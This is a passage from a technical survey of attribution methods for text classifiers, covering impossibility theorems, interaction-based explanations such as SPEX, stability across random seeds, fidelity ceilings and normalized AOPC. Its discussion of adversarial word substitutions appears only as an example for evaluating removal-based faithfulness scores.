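- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values and that some baseline inputs have values outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be able to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks usually can.

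The proof is easiest to understand with a single feature. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 6 based only on her income. Completeness requires the attribution to equal 6 minus the average score over the baseline incomes. One can set that average to anything by changing the model only for incomes far from hers. An average of 6 gives an attribution of 0, and an average of 1 gives 5. Whatever the average is, the score near her income can still rise, fall or stay flat. The attribution can therefore be 0 even if a small raise would change her score sharply, and 5 even if it would not change her score at all. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the proof can use models that depend on only one of them.

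Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity, the chance of not reporting it when the model has a specified alternative behaviour. Both are worst cases over all models in the class. For any test that looks only at the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no such test beats guessing in the worst case. Such tests may do better on a typical trained network.

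Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence on less extreme cases. For a family of simple one-feature models with random coefficients and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for a quarter to a half of the models. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all methods were near chance on the images. None of the experiments used text.

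The theorem doesn't directly cover tokens that are either present or absent, because it requires features with more than a few possible values. Integrated gradients work on embeddings, which are continuous, but few people want to know the effect of a small change in one of 768 coordinates. The models in the proof also don't need any interactions, only a nonlinear response to one feature, which is impossible when that feature is a single token with two states.

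Interactions bring the problem back. With two tokens, the Shapley value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing the token from the full text. The second is the token's effect when the other token is absent. If the outputs are probabilities and the Shapley value is 0.5, the first bracket can be anywhere from 0, as under OR, to 1, as under AND. A user therefore can't tell from the Shapley value alone whether removing the token would change the prediction.

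Several options remain possible. Attributions do describe linear models correctly, and gradients correctly describe the response to sufficiently small changes. One can also query the model directly. To find out whether it reacts to a feature it should ignore, Bilodeau and colleagues try $n$ random values of that feature and look for a change in output larger than $\varepsilon$. If the feature varies by up to $\delta$ and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input, this test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

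$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent when $L=1$, the feature changes by 5 per cent and the output changes by 1 per cent. However, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features together would take roughly 20,000.

For text, the direct approach can take very little computation. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier would still label a review positive without "charming" can remove the word and run the classifier once. The result depends on the placeholder that replaces the word, but the test doesn't assume that tokens act separately.

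### Adding interactions to the explanation

Another response is to assign numbers to groups of tokens as well as to single tokens. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 when their token is present and 0 when it is absent, then OR is exactly $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and AND is exactly $x_1x_2$. Giving the pair its own term removes the contradiction.

In longer texts, the interaction between two tokens can depend on the remaining tokens. *Interaction indices* such as Faith-Shap extend Shapley values to pairs, triples and larger groups. They require a lot of computation because they consider every group up to a chosen size. A text of 20 tokens has 1,350 single tokens, pairs and triples, while a text of 500 has about 20.8 million. According to Kang and colleagues, these methods are practical for up to about 20 inputs, far fewer than the number of words in most film reviews.

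Kang and colleagues' own method, SPEX, avoids listing all the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter and that those few are small. It represents the classifier's output on every possible masked version of a text as a sum:

$$f(\mathbf{m}) = \sum_{\mathbf{k}} (-1)^{\langle \mathbf{m},\mathbf{k}\rangle} F(\mathbf{k})$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ lists which tokens are present, $\mathbf{k}$ stands for a group of tokens, and $F(\mathbf{k})$ is that group's coefficient. The coefficient is added if an even number of the group's tokens are present and subtracted if an odd number are. Each single token has a coefficient of −1/4 for both OR and AND. The coefficient of the pair is −1/4 for OR and +1/4 for AND, so this representation distinguishes the two functions, which Shapley values do not.

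To find the large coefficients, SPEX borrows from the theory of sending messages over a noisy line:

1. It runs the classifier on masked texts chosen so that the many coefficients fall into a smaller number of bins, with the coefficients in each bin added together. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
2. It shifts the masks in a planned way. Each shift reverses the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which tokens are in its group. The resulting pattern of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code allows for noise.
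3. It takes account of the coefficients found so far and repeats the search until no more turn up.

A text of 100 tokens has about 79 million groups of up to five tokens, but finding such groups takes about 20,000 runs of the classifier.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on two question-answering datasets with a generative model. They masked inputs at random and measured how much of the resulting variation in the model's output each explanation could predict. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20 per cent better than methods that score tokens separately. Masking the inputs that SPEX identified as most influential also changed the output more than masking those identified by the other methods.

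One SPEX case study uses a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one. This interpretation is plausible but rests on a single example.

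SPEX still requires a lot of computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of three tokens matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80 per cent of the slightly smaller groups inside an influential group were also among the most influential. ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks, because decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy.

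Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15 to 25 per cent better than a sparse linear model similar to LIME's. The linear model stopped improving as Butler and colleagues added more masked texts, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This is good evidence that interactions affect the outputs on masked texts, but weaker evidence about intact ones. Both methods mask about half the tokens on average, so with a 300-word review nearly every mask removes between 120 and 180 words. The test texts are masked just as heavily. An explanation could therefore do well on the test and still be wrong about the effect of removing one or two words, especially if the classifier never saw mask tokens during training.

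The choice of test also affects comparisons with SHAP. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can score below zero, meaning it predicts worse than always guessing the average output. But SHAP gives the most weight to texts with almost all or almost none of their tokens, and random masking rarely produces such texts.

### Phrases and sentences as units

A simpler solution is to group tokens before computing an attribution. Treating "never fails" as one unit avoids having to divide its effect between two words, but the attribution then does not show how the words interact or which one was responsible.

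A phrase's attribution as a unit can differ from the sum of its tokens' attributions. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when all three tokens of its input are present, and 0 otherwise, so each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. The values of the first two tokens add up to 2/3, but if those tokens are treated as one unit, there are only two players and the unit gets 1/2. The gap can be larger with occlusion. Under the OR rule, "funny" and "charming" would each get 0, but removing them together lowers the output by 1.

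*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses whole sentences rather than single tokens. Sentences are easy to identify automatically, and they usually contain the whole of a negation or fixed expression, which causes problems when tokens are treated singly. Removing a sentence also leaves the rest of the text grammatical. Sentences can still be redundant, though. If one sentence calls a film wonderful and another calls it superb, removing only one of them may have no effect.

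Having fewer units also makes SHAP more reliable. A review of ten sentences has 1,024 combinations of present and absent sentences, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Zafar and colleagues sampled per text. With 200 tokens, a similar sample covers a negligible share of the possible combinations. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and compared the top-ranked quarter of the units using Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across three datasets and four models, the typical overlap was between 12 and 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. When they scored sentences by adding up token attributions, the sentence rankings often varied more between runs than the token rankings did.

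They also applied two tests from the earlier study by Zafar, Donini and colleagues. One compares explanations from two copies of a classifier that differ only in their random starting parameters, and more overlap is supposed to be better. Explanations based on sentences overlapped more than those based on tokens in 8 of 12 cases, but less in all four that used Wikipedia articles. With BERT, the top quarter of sentences was identical for the two copies in 53 per cent of film reviews, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical.

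However, low overlap doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. If a review contains two redundant words, one copy of the classifier may rely on the first word and another copy on the second, in which case faithful explanations of the two copies would differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information.

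The other test compares a trained classifier with one whose later layers contain random numbers. Less overlap between their top-ranked tokens or sentences is supposed to be better. Sentences did better than tokens in 10 of 12 cases with SHAP, but not with integrated gradients. For BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had no top sentences in common in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for tokens. Much of this could be due to the small number of sentences. In a review of eight sentences, two randomly chosen pairs have no sentence in common 54 per cent of the time, so the typical overlap would be zero. Two random quarters of a long list of tokens overlap by about 14 per cent. Chance alone could therefore give sentences an advantage of about 14 points, and Zafar and colleagues measured a typical difference of 17 points for BERT on these reviews.

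They also asked crowdworkers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some saw plain text, while others saw about 10 per cent of it highlighted, as either single tokens or whole sentences:

| Highlighting | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: time (s) | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 | 62% | 2,292 |
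| Tokens | 80% | 2,084 | 61% | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 | 65% | 2,047 |

Zafar and colleagues describe the advantage of sentences over tokens as significant, but their tests found no significant difference in accuracy. The p-values were 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 they set to correct for multiple comparisons. On the reviews, people did best with no highlighting. A significant result would still show only that sentences are more useful to people, not that they are more faithful to the classifier.

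Interactions can be measured between units larger than tokens, such as sentences. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to the sentences of Wikipedia articles. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer the question.

### Removal scores for pairs and spans

Ordinary removal scores aren't a fair way to compare explanations made of different units. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. An explanation that uses single tokens might rank "Rodney" or "California" highly. One that uses token pairs might link "USA" with "California". One that uses pairs of *spans*, or runs of adjacent words, might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles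 County". Removing the top item removes one word from the first explanation, two from the second and ten from the third, so the span explanation would probably have the largest effect simply because it removes the most text.

One study in the thesis, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, solves this by setting a *matched token budget* for each text. If the top $k$ span pairs contain $\theta$ different tokens, the evaluator compares removing them with removing the top $\theta$ single tokens, and with removing enough token pairs to reach $\theta$ different tokens. Reaching the example's budget of ten words takes five token pairs if none overlap, and more if some do. The evaluator repeats this for different values of $k$ and averages the results.

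Sun and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the share of removals that change the predicted class, and sufficiency as the share of cases in which the class stays the same when only the selected tokens remain. Higher is better for both measures under these definitions. They tested two datasets of paired texts, two models and three ways of computing importance, which gives 12 comparisons. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons and token pairs in the other five. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons and single tokens in three.

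The researchers attribute the low comprehensiveness of spans to words such as "the" and "in", which make a span coherent and use up the budget without affecting the prediction. They attribute the high sufficiency to the same coherence, but this effect could be a flaw in the test. Ten words in two runs look more like ordinary text than ten scattered words, so a classifier may handle them better whether or not it relied on them for its original prediction. The study's random baseline doesn't control for this, as random spans of the same lengths would, because it selects scattered tokens.

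Even with a matched budget, a single ranking also can't always give the best set of words to remove at every set size. Suppose two redundant words of praise together account for 0.7 of the output and a third word for 0.3. The best single word to remove is the third, but the best two to remove are the redundant pair. No ranking can give both, because a word removed at the first step stays removed at the second. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues therefore choose a new set for each number of removals. This allows explanations that include interactions to make use of them, but comparing such sets with an ordinary ranking tests the way of choosing words as well as the attributions.

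Finally, removing all the tokens in a pair or span doesn't show that they interact. Sun and colleagues flatten each explanation into a set of tokens, so two unrelated but important words would score as well as two that only matter together. Testing the claimed interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$ requires removing each one alone and then both:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

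This is the interaction from the two-token example, measured with the rest of the text in place. If it is close to zero, the two tokens affect the output separately in that text, even if their combined effect is large.

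## Comparing one classifier with another

Yoo and Qi suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT, based on a gap in AOPC between the two. The gap could come from the architecture, but it could also come from chance variation between training runs, differences in how the classifiers react to missing words, or differences in the highest score each can reach under any attribution. Later studies have examined these other causes.

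### Two copies with different random seeds

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar and colleagues trained every classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller "distilled" version of each) and four datasets (SST-2, IMDB, financial headlines, and short biographies sorted into 28 professions). In each of the 16 pairs, the two copies made the same prediction on 88 to 98 per cent of texts.

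Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens under each copy for texts on which the copies agreed. The average Jaccard overlap was 68 out of 100 for plain gradients, 67 for SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy versions of the input), 65 for SHAP and 56 for integrated gradients. Overlaps of 56 and 68 mean the copies shared roughly 72 and 81 per cent of their top tokens. Individual results varied widely. With integrated gradients on IMDB, the overlap was 82 for the two copies of DistilBERT and 36 for the two copies of RoBERTa.

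One SST-2 review calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both copies of BERT labelled the review positive. The six tokens that plain gradients ranked highest for each copy had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One copy's six also included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly".

Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the attribution methods, because they assume that nearly equivalent classifiers should receive the same attributions. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) makes the same assumption and applies the test to ten BERT models whose pretraining also started from different seeds. But the assumption is based on Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom, which only covers networks with identical outputs on *all* inputs. Agreeing on the class of most test texts is a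 much weaker condition. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class model one can construct another that gives every input the same label as the original does but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom, so the low overlap between the two copies' attributions must come from differences between the copies themselves, apart from small errors in approximating the integral. The cause is less clear for SHAP, because its results vary somewhat even between two runs on the same classifier.

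The effect of the seed also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with different seeds and kept those with equivalent accuracy. They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. To measure stability, they correlated each model's attribution with the average attribution of the others.

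In Loncour and colleagues' simplest task, each ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and only the name distinguished the classes. The models' attributions agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words lowered the agreement slightly. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the other class. For that class, the correlation between the models' attributions fell to about 0.7. Attribution methods score only the tokens that are present, so they cannot highlight a missing name.

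The largest differences appeared between two realistic tasks: telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and telling French news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have a more distinctive vocabulary, although the tasks also differ in language and text length. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that different starting values changed attributions only to a limited extent, though more in longer sentences. It correlated the scores of all tokens instead of comparing only the top ones, which may partly explain why it found a smaller effect.

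These studies show that the seed changes which tokens rank highest, but they don't show that it changes removal scores. Crothers and colleagues cite Zafar and colleagues for the claim that otherwise identical models can get dramatically different faithfulness scores, but Zafar and colleagues reported such scores for only one of the two trained copies. The scores probably vary too, since the copies' top tokens differ so much. To find out how much of a gap between BERT and RoBERTa is due to chance, one would have to train several copies of each and compare the gap with the spread among copies of the same model.

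### A classifier with random top layers

Zafar and colleagues' other test compares a trained classifier with an "untrained" one. They expected the two classifiers' attributions to differ, and the untrained one's to do no better than random numbers. Neither expectation held consistently. With plain gradients, the top tokens of the trained and untrained classifiers had an average overlap of 69, about the same as for two trained copies. The overlap was 64 with SmoothGrad and 50 with integrated gradients. Only SHAP's attributions clearly differed between the two, with an overlap of 29. In one headline about Nokia's falling share price, plain gradients highlighted the same eight tokens for both classifiers, including the comma and the full stop.

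The word "untrained" is misleading here. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the study of image classifiers that inspired the test, replaced the parameters of the whole network with random values. Zafar and colleagues replaced only the layers on top of the encoder. The encoder kept everything it had learned in pretraining and, in the cases where they had fine-tuned its last two layers, what it had learned about the task.

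Their accuracy suggests how much of their training was left. On SST-2, which has two classes of almost equal size, guessing would be right about half the time. The untrained BERT classifier was right only 21 per cent of the time, so it had separated the classes fairly well but attached the labels the wrong way round. The random layers in DistilRoBERTa happened to attach them correctly, and that "untrained" classifier was right 80 per cent of the time.

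Even with a completely random network, an attribution should be able to beat a random ranking, because a useless model still responds more strongly to some tokens than to others. SHAP's good scores on the untrained classifiers are therefore no evidence against SHAP. They are a problem for anyone who uses removal scores to rate classifiers. Subtracting Zafar and colleagues' infidelity figures from 100 gives the fidelity of their BERT classifiers:

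| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Fidelity, SHAP | Fidelity, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | trained | 83 | 40 | 28 |
| Headlines | untrained | 19 | 44 | 27 |
| SST-2 | trained | 87 | 78 | 39 |
| SST-2 | untrained | 21 | 74 | 51 |
| IMDB | trained | 92 | 90 | 42 |
| IMDB | untrained | 27 | 91 | 58 |
| Biographies | trained | 86 | 85 | 49 |
| Biographies | untrained | 3 | 91 | 75 |

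On three of the four datasets, fidelity was higher for BERT with untrained, random top layers than for trained BERT, so higher fidelity does not show that a classifier is more interpretable. SHAP's fidelity was higher for the untrained classifier in ten of the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, probably because untrained classifiers change their answers more easily. The results for random rankings fit this explanation. On the biographies, masking tokens in random order gave a fidelity of 75 for the untrained classifier and 49 for the trained one.

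Subtracting the random ranking's score helps when comparing classifiers. SHAP's lead over the random ranking is larger for the trained classifier than for the untrained one on SST-2 (39 points against 23), IMDB (48 against 33) and the biographies (36 against 16), but not on the headlines. Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing a score with an untrained model's score before using it.

One of the 16 untrained classifiers, RoBERTa with random top layers, had the opposite problem. It gave nearly every IMDB review the same label, so removing tokens could rarely change its answer, and its fidelity was at most 1 for every attribution method. (Zafar and colleagues attribute this result to DistilBERT in their text, but their tables point to RoBERTa.)

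*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found, in experiments on images, that the choice of task can distort the results of overlap tests. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, explanations of trained and random models looked clearly different. A high overlap on ordinary data may therefore occur because the same few features of each input strongly affect almost any network.

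### Texts that never change class

Crothers and colleagues compared eight classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. They ranked tokens using integrated gradients and replaced removed tokens with the unknown-word token. They also counted the inputs whose predicted label did not change when tokens were removed.

These counts make it possible to take the fidelity score apart. Non-flipping texts contribute zero to the average, so if they make up a share $q$ of all texts, then

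$$\text{Fidelity} = (1-q)\times \text{Fidelity}_{\text{flip}}$$

where $\text{Fidelity}_{\text{flip}}$ is the average over the texts that do flip. Dividing the published fidelity by the share of flipping texts gives the last column below. All figures are percentages except F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

| Dataset | Classifier | F1 | Fidelity | Never flip | Fidelity on flipping texts |
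|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0 | 76 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 71 |
| WikiToxic | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 33 |
| WikiToxic | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0 | 84 |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 86 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 83 |
| Climate change | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5 | 72 |
| Climate change | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0 | 84 |

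On WikiToxic, the two classifiers are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Among the texts whose predicted label flips, RoBERTa scores higher because its label flips after about 16 per cent of the tokens are removed, compared with about 67 per cent for BERT. BERT's overall score is higher only because its label flips on more texts.

The calculation assumes that both published columns describe the same texts. They probably do, because the fidelity scores come from about 200 texts per classifier and all the non-flipping shares are multiples of half a per cent, as they would be for 200 texts. But 14 per cent of 200 is only 28 texts, and RoBERTa's figure on Civil Comments would be based on only 12.

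The averages in the last column also cover different texts for each classifier. RoBERTa may flip mainly on comments with one obvious insult, where any decent ranking would succeed quickly, while BERT's average includes hundreds of other cases per thousand. Fidelity combines how often a classifier flips with how quickly it flips, and on this dataset BERT flips more often but RoBERTa flips more quickly. The reversal therefore doesn't make RoBERTa the more interpretable of the two.

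### Why a harmless comment should not flip

Whether removing tokens should flip a text's class depends on the task. A reader can no longer tell that a film review is positive once all the praise is removed. Removing words from a polite comment leaves it polite or makes it meaningless, but almost never makes it toxic. This is because harmless comments, like the sentences without "John", belong to their class because of what they lack.

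In the WikiToxic validation set, 90.84 per cent of comments are harmless. If a classifier labels every comment correctly and never calls a harmless one toxic because words are missing, removing tokens can change its label only on the other 9.16 per cent. Its fidelity is therefore at most 9.16, however good the attribution is. RoBERTa's score of 11.8 is close to that classifier's maximum.

BERT scored far above the ceiling, which was possible only because it made mistakes. Its label flipped on 91 per cent of the texts. If the sample had the same mix of comments as the validation set and BERT labelled most of the intact ones correctly, then at least 82 in every 100 texts were harmless comments that it labelled toxic as words were removed. These mistakes raise the fidelity score. RoBERTa made them less often, which many people would call robustness, as Crothers and colleagues do.

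They compare removal to an *adversarial attack*, a small change to the input that changes a classifier's answer but not the correct answer. In one of their examples, BERT correctly classifies a story about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. When an attack replaces "vote" with "election", BERT classifies the story as business news. Replacing "vote" with the unknown-word token has the same effect. The story has about 28 tokens, and BERT's answer changes after one is removed. The fidelity for this story is therefore about 96 per cent, but a developer worried about attacks would see the same change as a serious weakness.

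Low fidelity can be a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the attribution ranked the tokens badly, or that the classifier's output depends little on its input, as with the untrained RoBERTa that gave nearly every review the same label. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking", which doesn't imply that more of it is better.

If this view is right, training a classifier to resist attacks might be expected to lower its fidelity. Yoo and Qi had found the opposite for AOPC, with small gains after adversarial training. Crothers and colleagues tested the question on a larger scale by training 32 models, one for each combination of two architectures, four datasets and four attacks. The attacks changed words or single characters, and half of each training set consisted of attacked texts. On ordinary texts, fidelity changed as follows:

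| Dataset | Classifier | Before | After, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Climate change | BERT | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 |
| Climate change | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| WikiToxic | BERT | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 |
| WikiToxic | RoBERTa | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

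Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect across datasets. Their scores for ordinary texts do show some pattern, though. On SST-2 and the climate tweets, no score moved by more than four points, which could well be chance with about 200 texts per model. On the two datasets of online comments, all 16 scores rose, often by very large amounts.

The ceiling for WikiToxic suggests that these increases may have occurred because the training made the classifiers more likely to call a damaged comment toxic. Assuming the same mix of comments as before, a fidelity of 64.3 is only possible if at least 55 in every 100 texts are harmless comments that flip. Attacked texts contain odd spellings and misplaced words, and if most of them came from toxic comments, a classifier could learn to treat oddness itself as a sign of toxicity. This explanation is untested,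 and counting the texts that never flipped after the training would help to test it.

Before adversarial training, fidelity was usually higher on successfully attacked texts than on ordinary ones. For BERT on SST-2, it was 49.1 on ordinary texts and 87.9 on texts attacked with TextFooler. An attack changes as few tokens as possible, the attribution ranks those tokens highly, and masking them often restores the original prediction, so a high score here clearly means that the attack depends on few tokens. After adversarial training, fidelity varied widely even for a single model. RoBERTa trained against the HotFlip attack on Civil Comments scored 86.9 on ordinary comments and 1.0 on attacked ones.

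*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes the features of image classifiers easier for people to interpret, but can reduce the fidelity of explanations for other kinds of data. Neither Yoo and Qi's small gains nor the large gains on online comments are good evidence that adversarial training makes text classifiers more interpretable.

### The highest and lowest possible AOPC

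AOPC avoids the crudest form of the problem of non-flipping inputs, but it has a related one. Edin and colleagues found that the highest and lowest AOPC possible on a given text, across all attributions, depend on the classifier.

They demonstrate this with four toy models. Each has four inputs, all present at the start, and an output of 1 when nothing is missing:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4\\
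f_2 &= 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4\\
f_3 &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)\\
f_4 &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

For $f_1$, the most damaging order removes $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$. The output has fallen by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, and the average of these is 0.75. The least damaging order is the reverse, with falls of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 and an average of 0.5. No attribution can give $f_1$ an AOPC outside this range. The same calculation for all four models gives:

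| Model | Falls in the most damaging order | Highest AOPC | Falls in the least damaging order | Lowest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| $f_3$ | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| $f_4$ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

The models $f_1$ and $f_2$ are linear, so their weights are the correct attributions. Even with correct attributions, $f_2$ scores higher because most of its output depends on one input. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be desirable, but would measure it separately, using the entropy of the attributions. Entropy is higher when the weight is spread more evenly, and is about 1.8 bits for $f_1$ and 1.2 bits for $f_2$.

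A flawed attribution for $f_2$ can even score higher than the correct one for $f_1$. If it wrongly ranks $x_4$ above $x_3$, the falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 0.775. AOPC is no use for comparing attributions between the other two models, because the worst possible order for $f_4$ scores 0.65, which is more than the best possible order for $f_3$.

Edin and colleagues expect fidelity to have the same problem. Suppose the predicted class changes when the output falls below 0.5. With correct attributions, $f_1$'s prediction changes after two removals and $f_2$'s after one, so fidelity is 0.5 for $f_1$ and 0.75 for $f_2$.

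The limits also differ in real classifiers. Edin and colleagues tried every removal order on 339 Yelp reviews with a median length of five words. The highest possible AOPC was typically about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and about 0.8 for a BERT model, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible result for the RoBERTa model but a poor one for the BERT model. Training data may explain part of this gap, since the RoBERTa model was trained on IMDB film reviews and the BERT model on Yelp reviews.

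### Normalized AOPC and the search for the limits

Edin and colleagues' solution is to state where a score lies between the two limits. Write $A$ for the AOPC of the attribution's order, and $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest AOPC of any order on the same text and classifier. *Normalized AOPC* is

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

The most damaging order scores 1 and the least damaging scores 0. This formula comes from the algorithm in Edin and colleagues' paper. The equation in the main text, including in the conference version, incorrectly subtracts $A_{\max}$ in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0.

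After normalization, the correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score 1. The flawed attribution for $f_2$ scores $(0.775-0.35)/(0.9-0.35)$, or about 0.77, so it no longer scores higher than the correct one for $f_1$. The same formula applies to sufficiency, except that lower is better.

Finding the limits is expensive. A text of 12 tokens has about 479 million possible orders. Many of them pass through the same partly masked texts, of which there are only 4,096, but this number doubles with every additional token. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a *beam search*, an idea they adapt from Zhou and Shah:

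1. Try removing each token on its own, and keep the $B$ removals with the largest fall in output.
2. Extend each of these by every possible next token, and keep the $B$ partial orders with the largest total fall so far.
3. Continue until all the tokens are gone. The best remaining order gives the estimate of $A_{\max}$.
4. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest falls instead, to estimate $A_{\min}$.

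This search takes about $BN^2$ runs of the classifier for a text of $N$ tokens, compared with $N$ for ordinary AOPC. With $B=5$ and 100 tokens, that is about 50,000 runs, which took around a minute on a fast graphics processor. A text of 512 tokens took ten minutes, so a thousand such texts would take about a week. But the limits don't depend on the attribution, so one search per text is enough for any number of attribution methods.

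A beam that is too narrow can miss the best order. For example, removing any one input of the model $f_3$ has no effect, so a search with $B=1$ picks one arbitrarily. If it picks $x_3$, it removes $x_4$ next, because that gives a fall of 0.3, more than the alternatives. It never tries removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, which would have given a fall of 0.7. The search then returns a highest AOPC of 0.4 instead of 0.6, and an attribution with the right order gets an absurd normalized score of about 3.7.

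This may be why AG-News required a width of 1,000 instead of 5, which means about 1.4 million runs for a typical text of 37 words. The first version of the study, from 2024, covered only sentiment classifiers and used a width of 5 throughout, so Edin and colleagues found the problem only when they added other tasks. They now choose the width by doubling it until the limits stop changing noticeably for two rounds in a row. This rule is sensible but offers no guarantee, because a search could stall for two rounds and still find a better order at the next width.

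### How normalization changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues count eleven studies, including Chen and Ji's, that compare AOPC between models, and warn that these studies' conclusions may be misleading. To see how much normalization matters, they scored twelve classifiers with up to eight attribution methods on five datasets. They compared the rankings before and after normalization using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if half the pairs do, and −1 if all the pairs swap.

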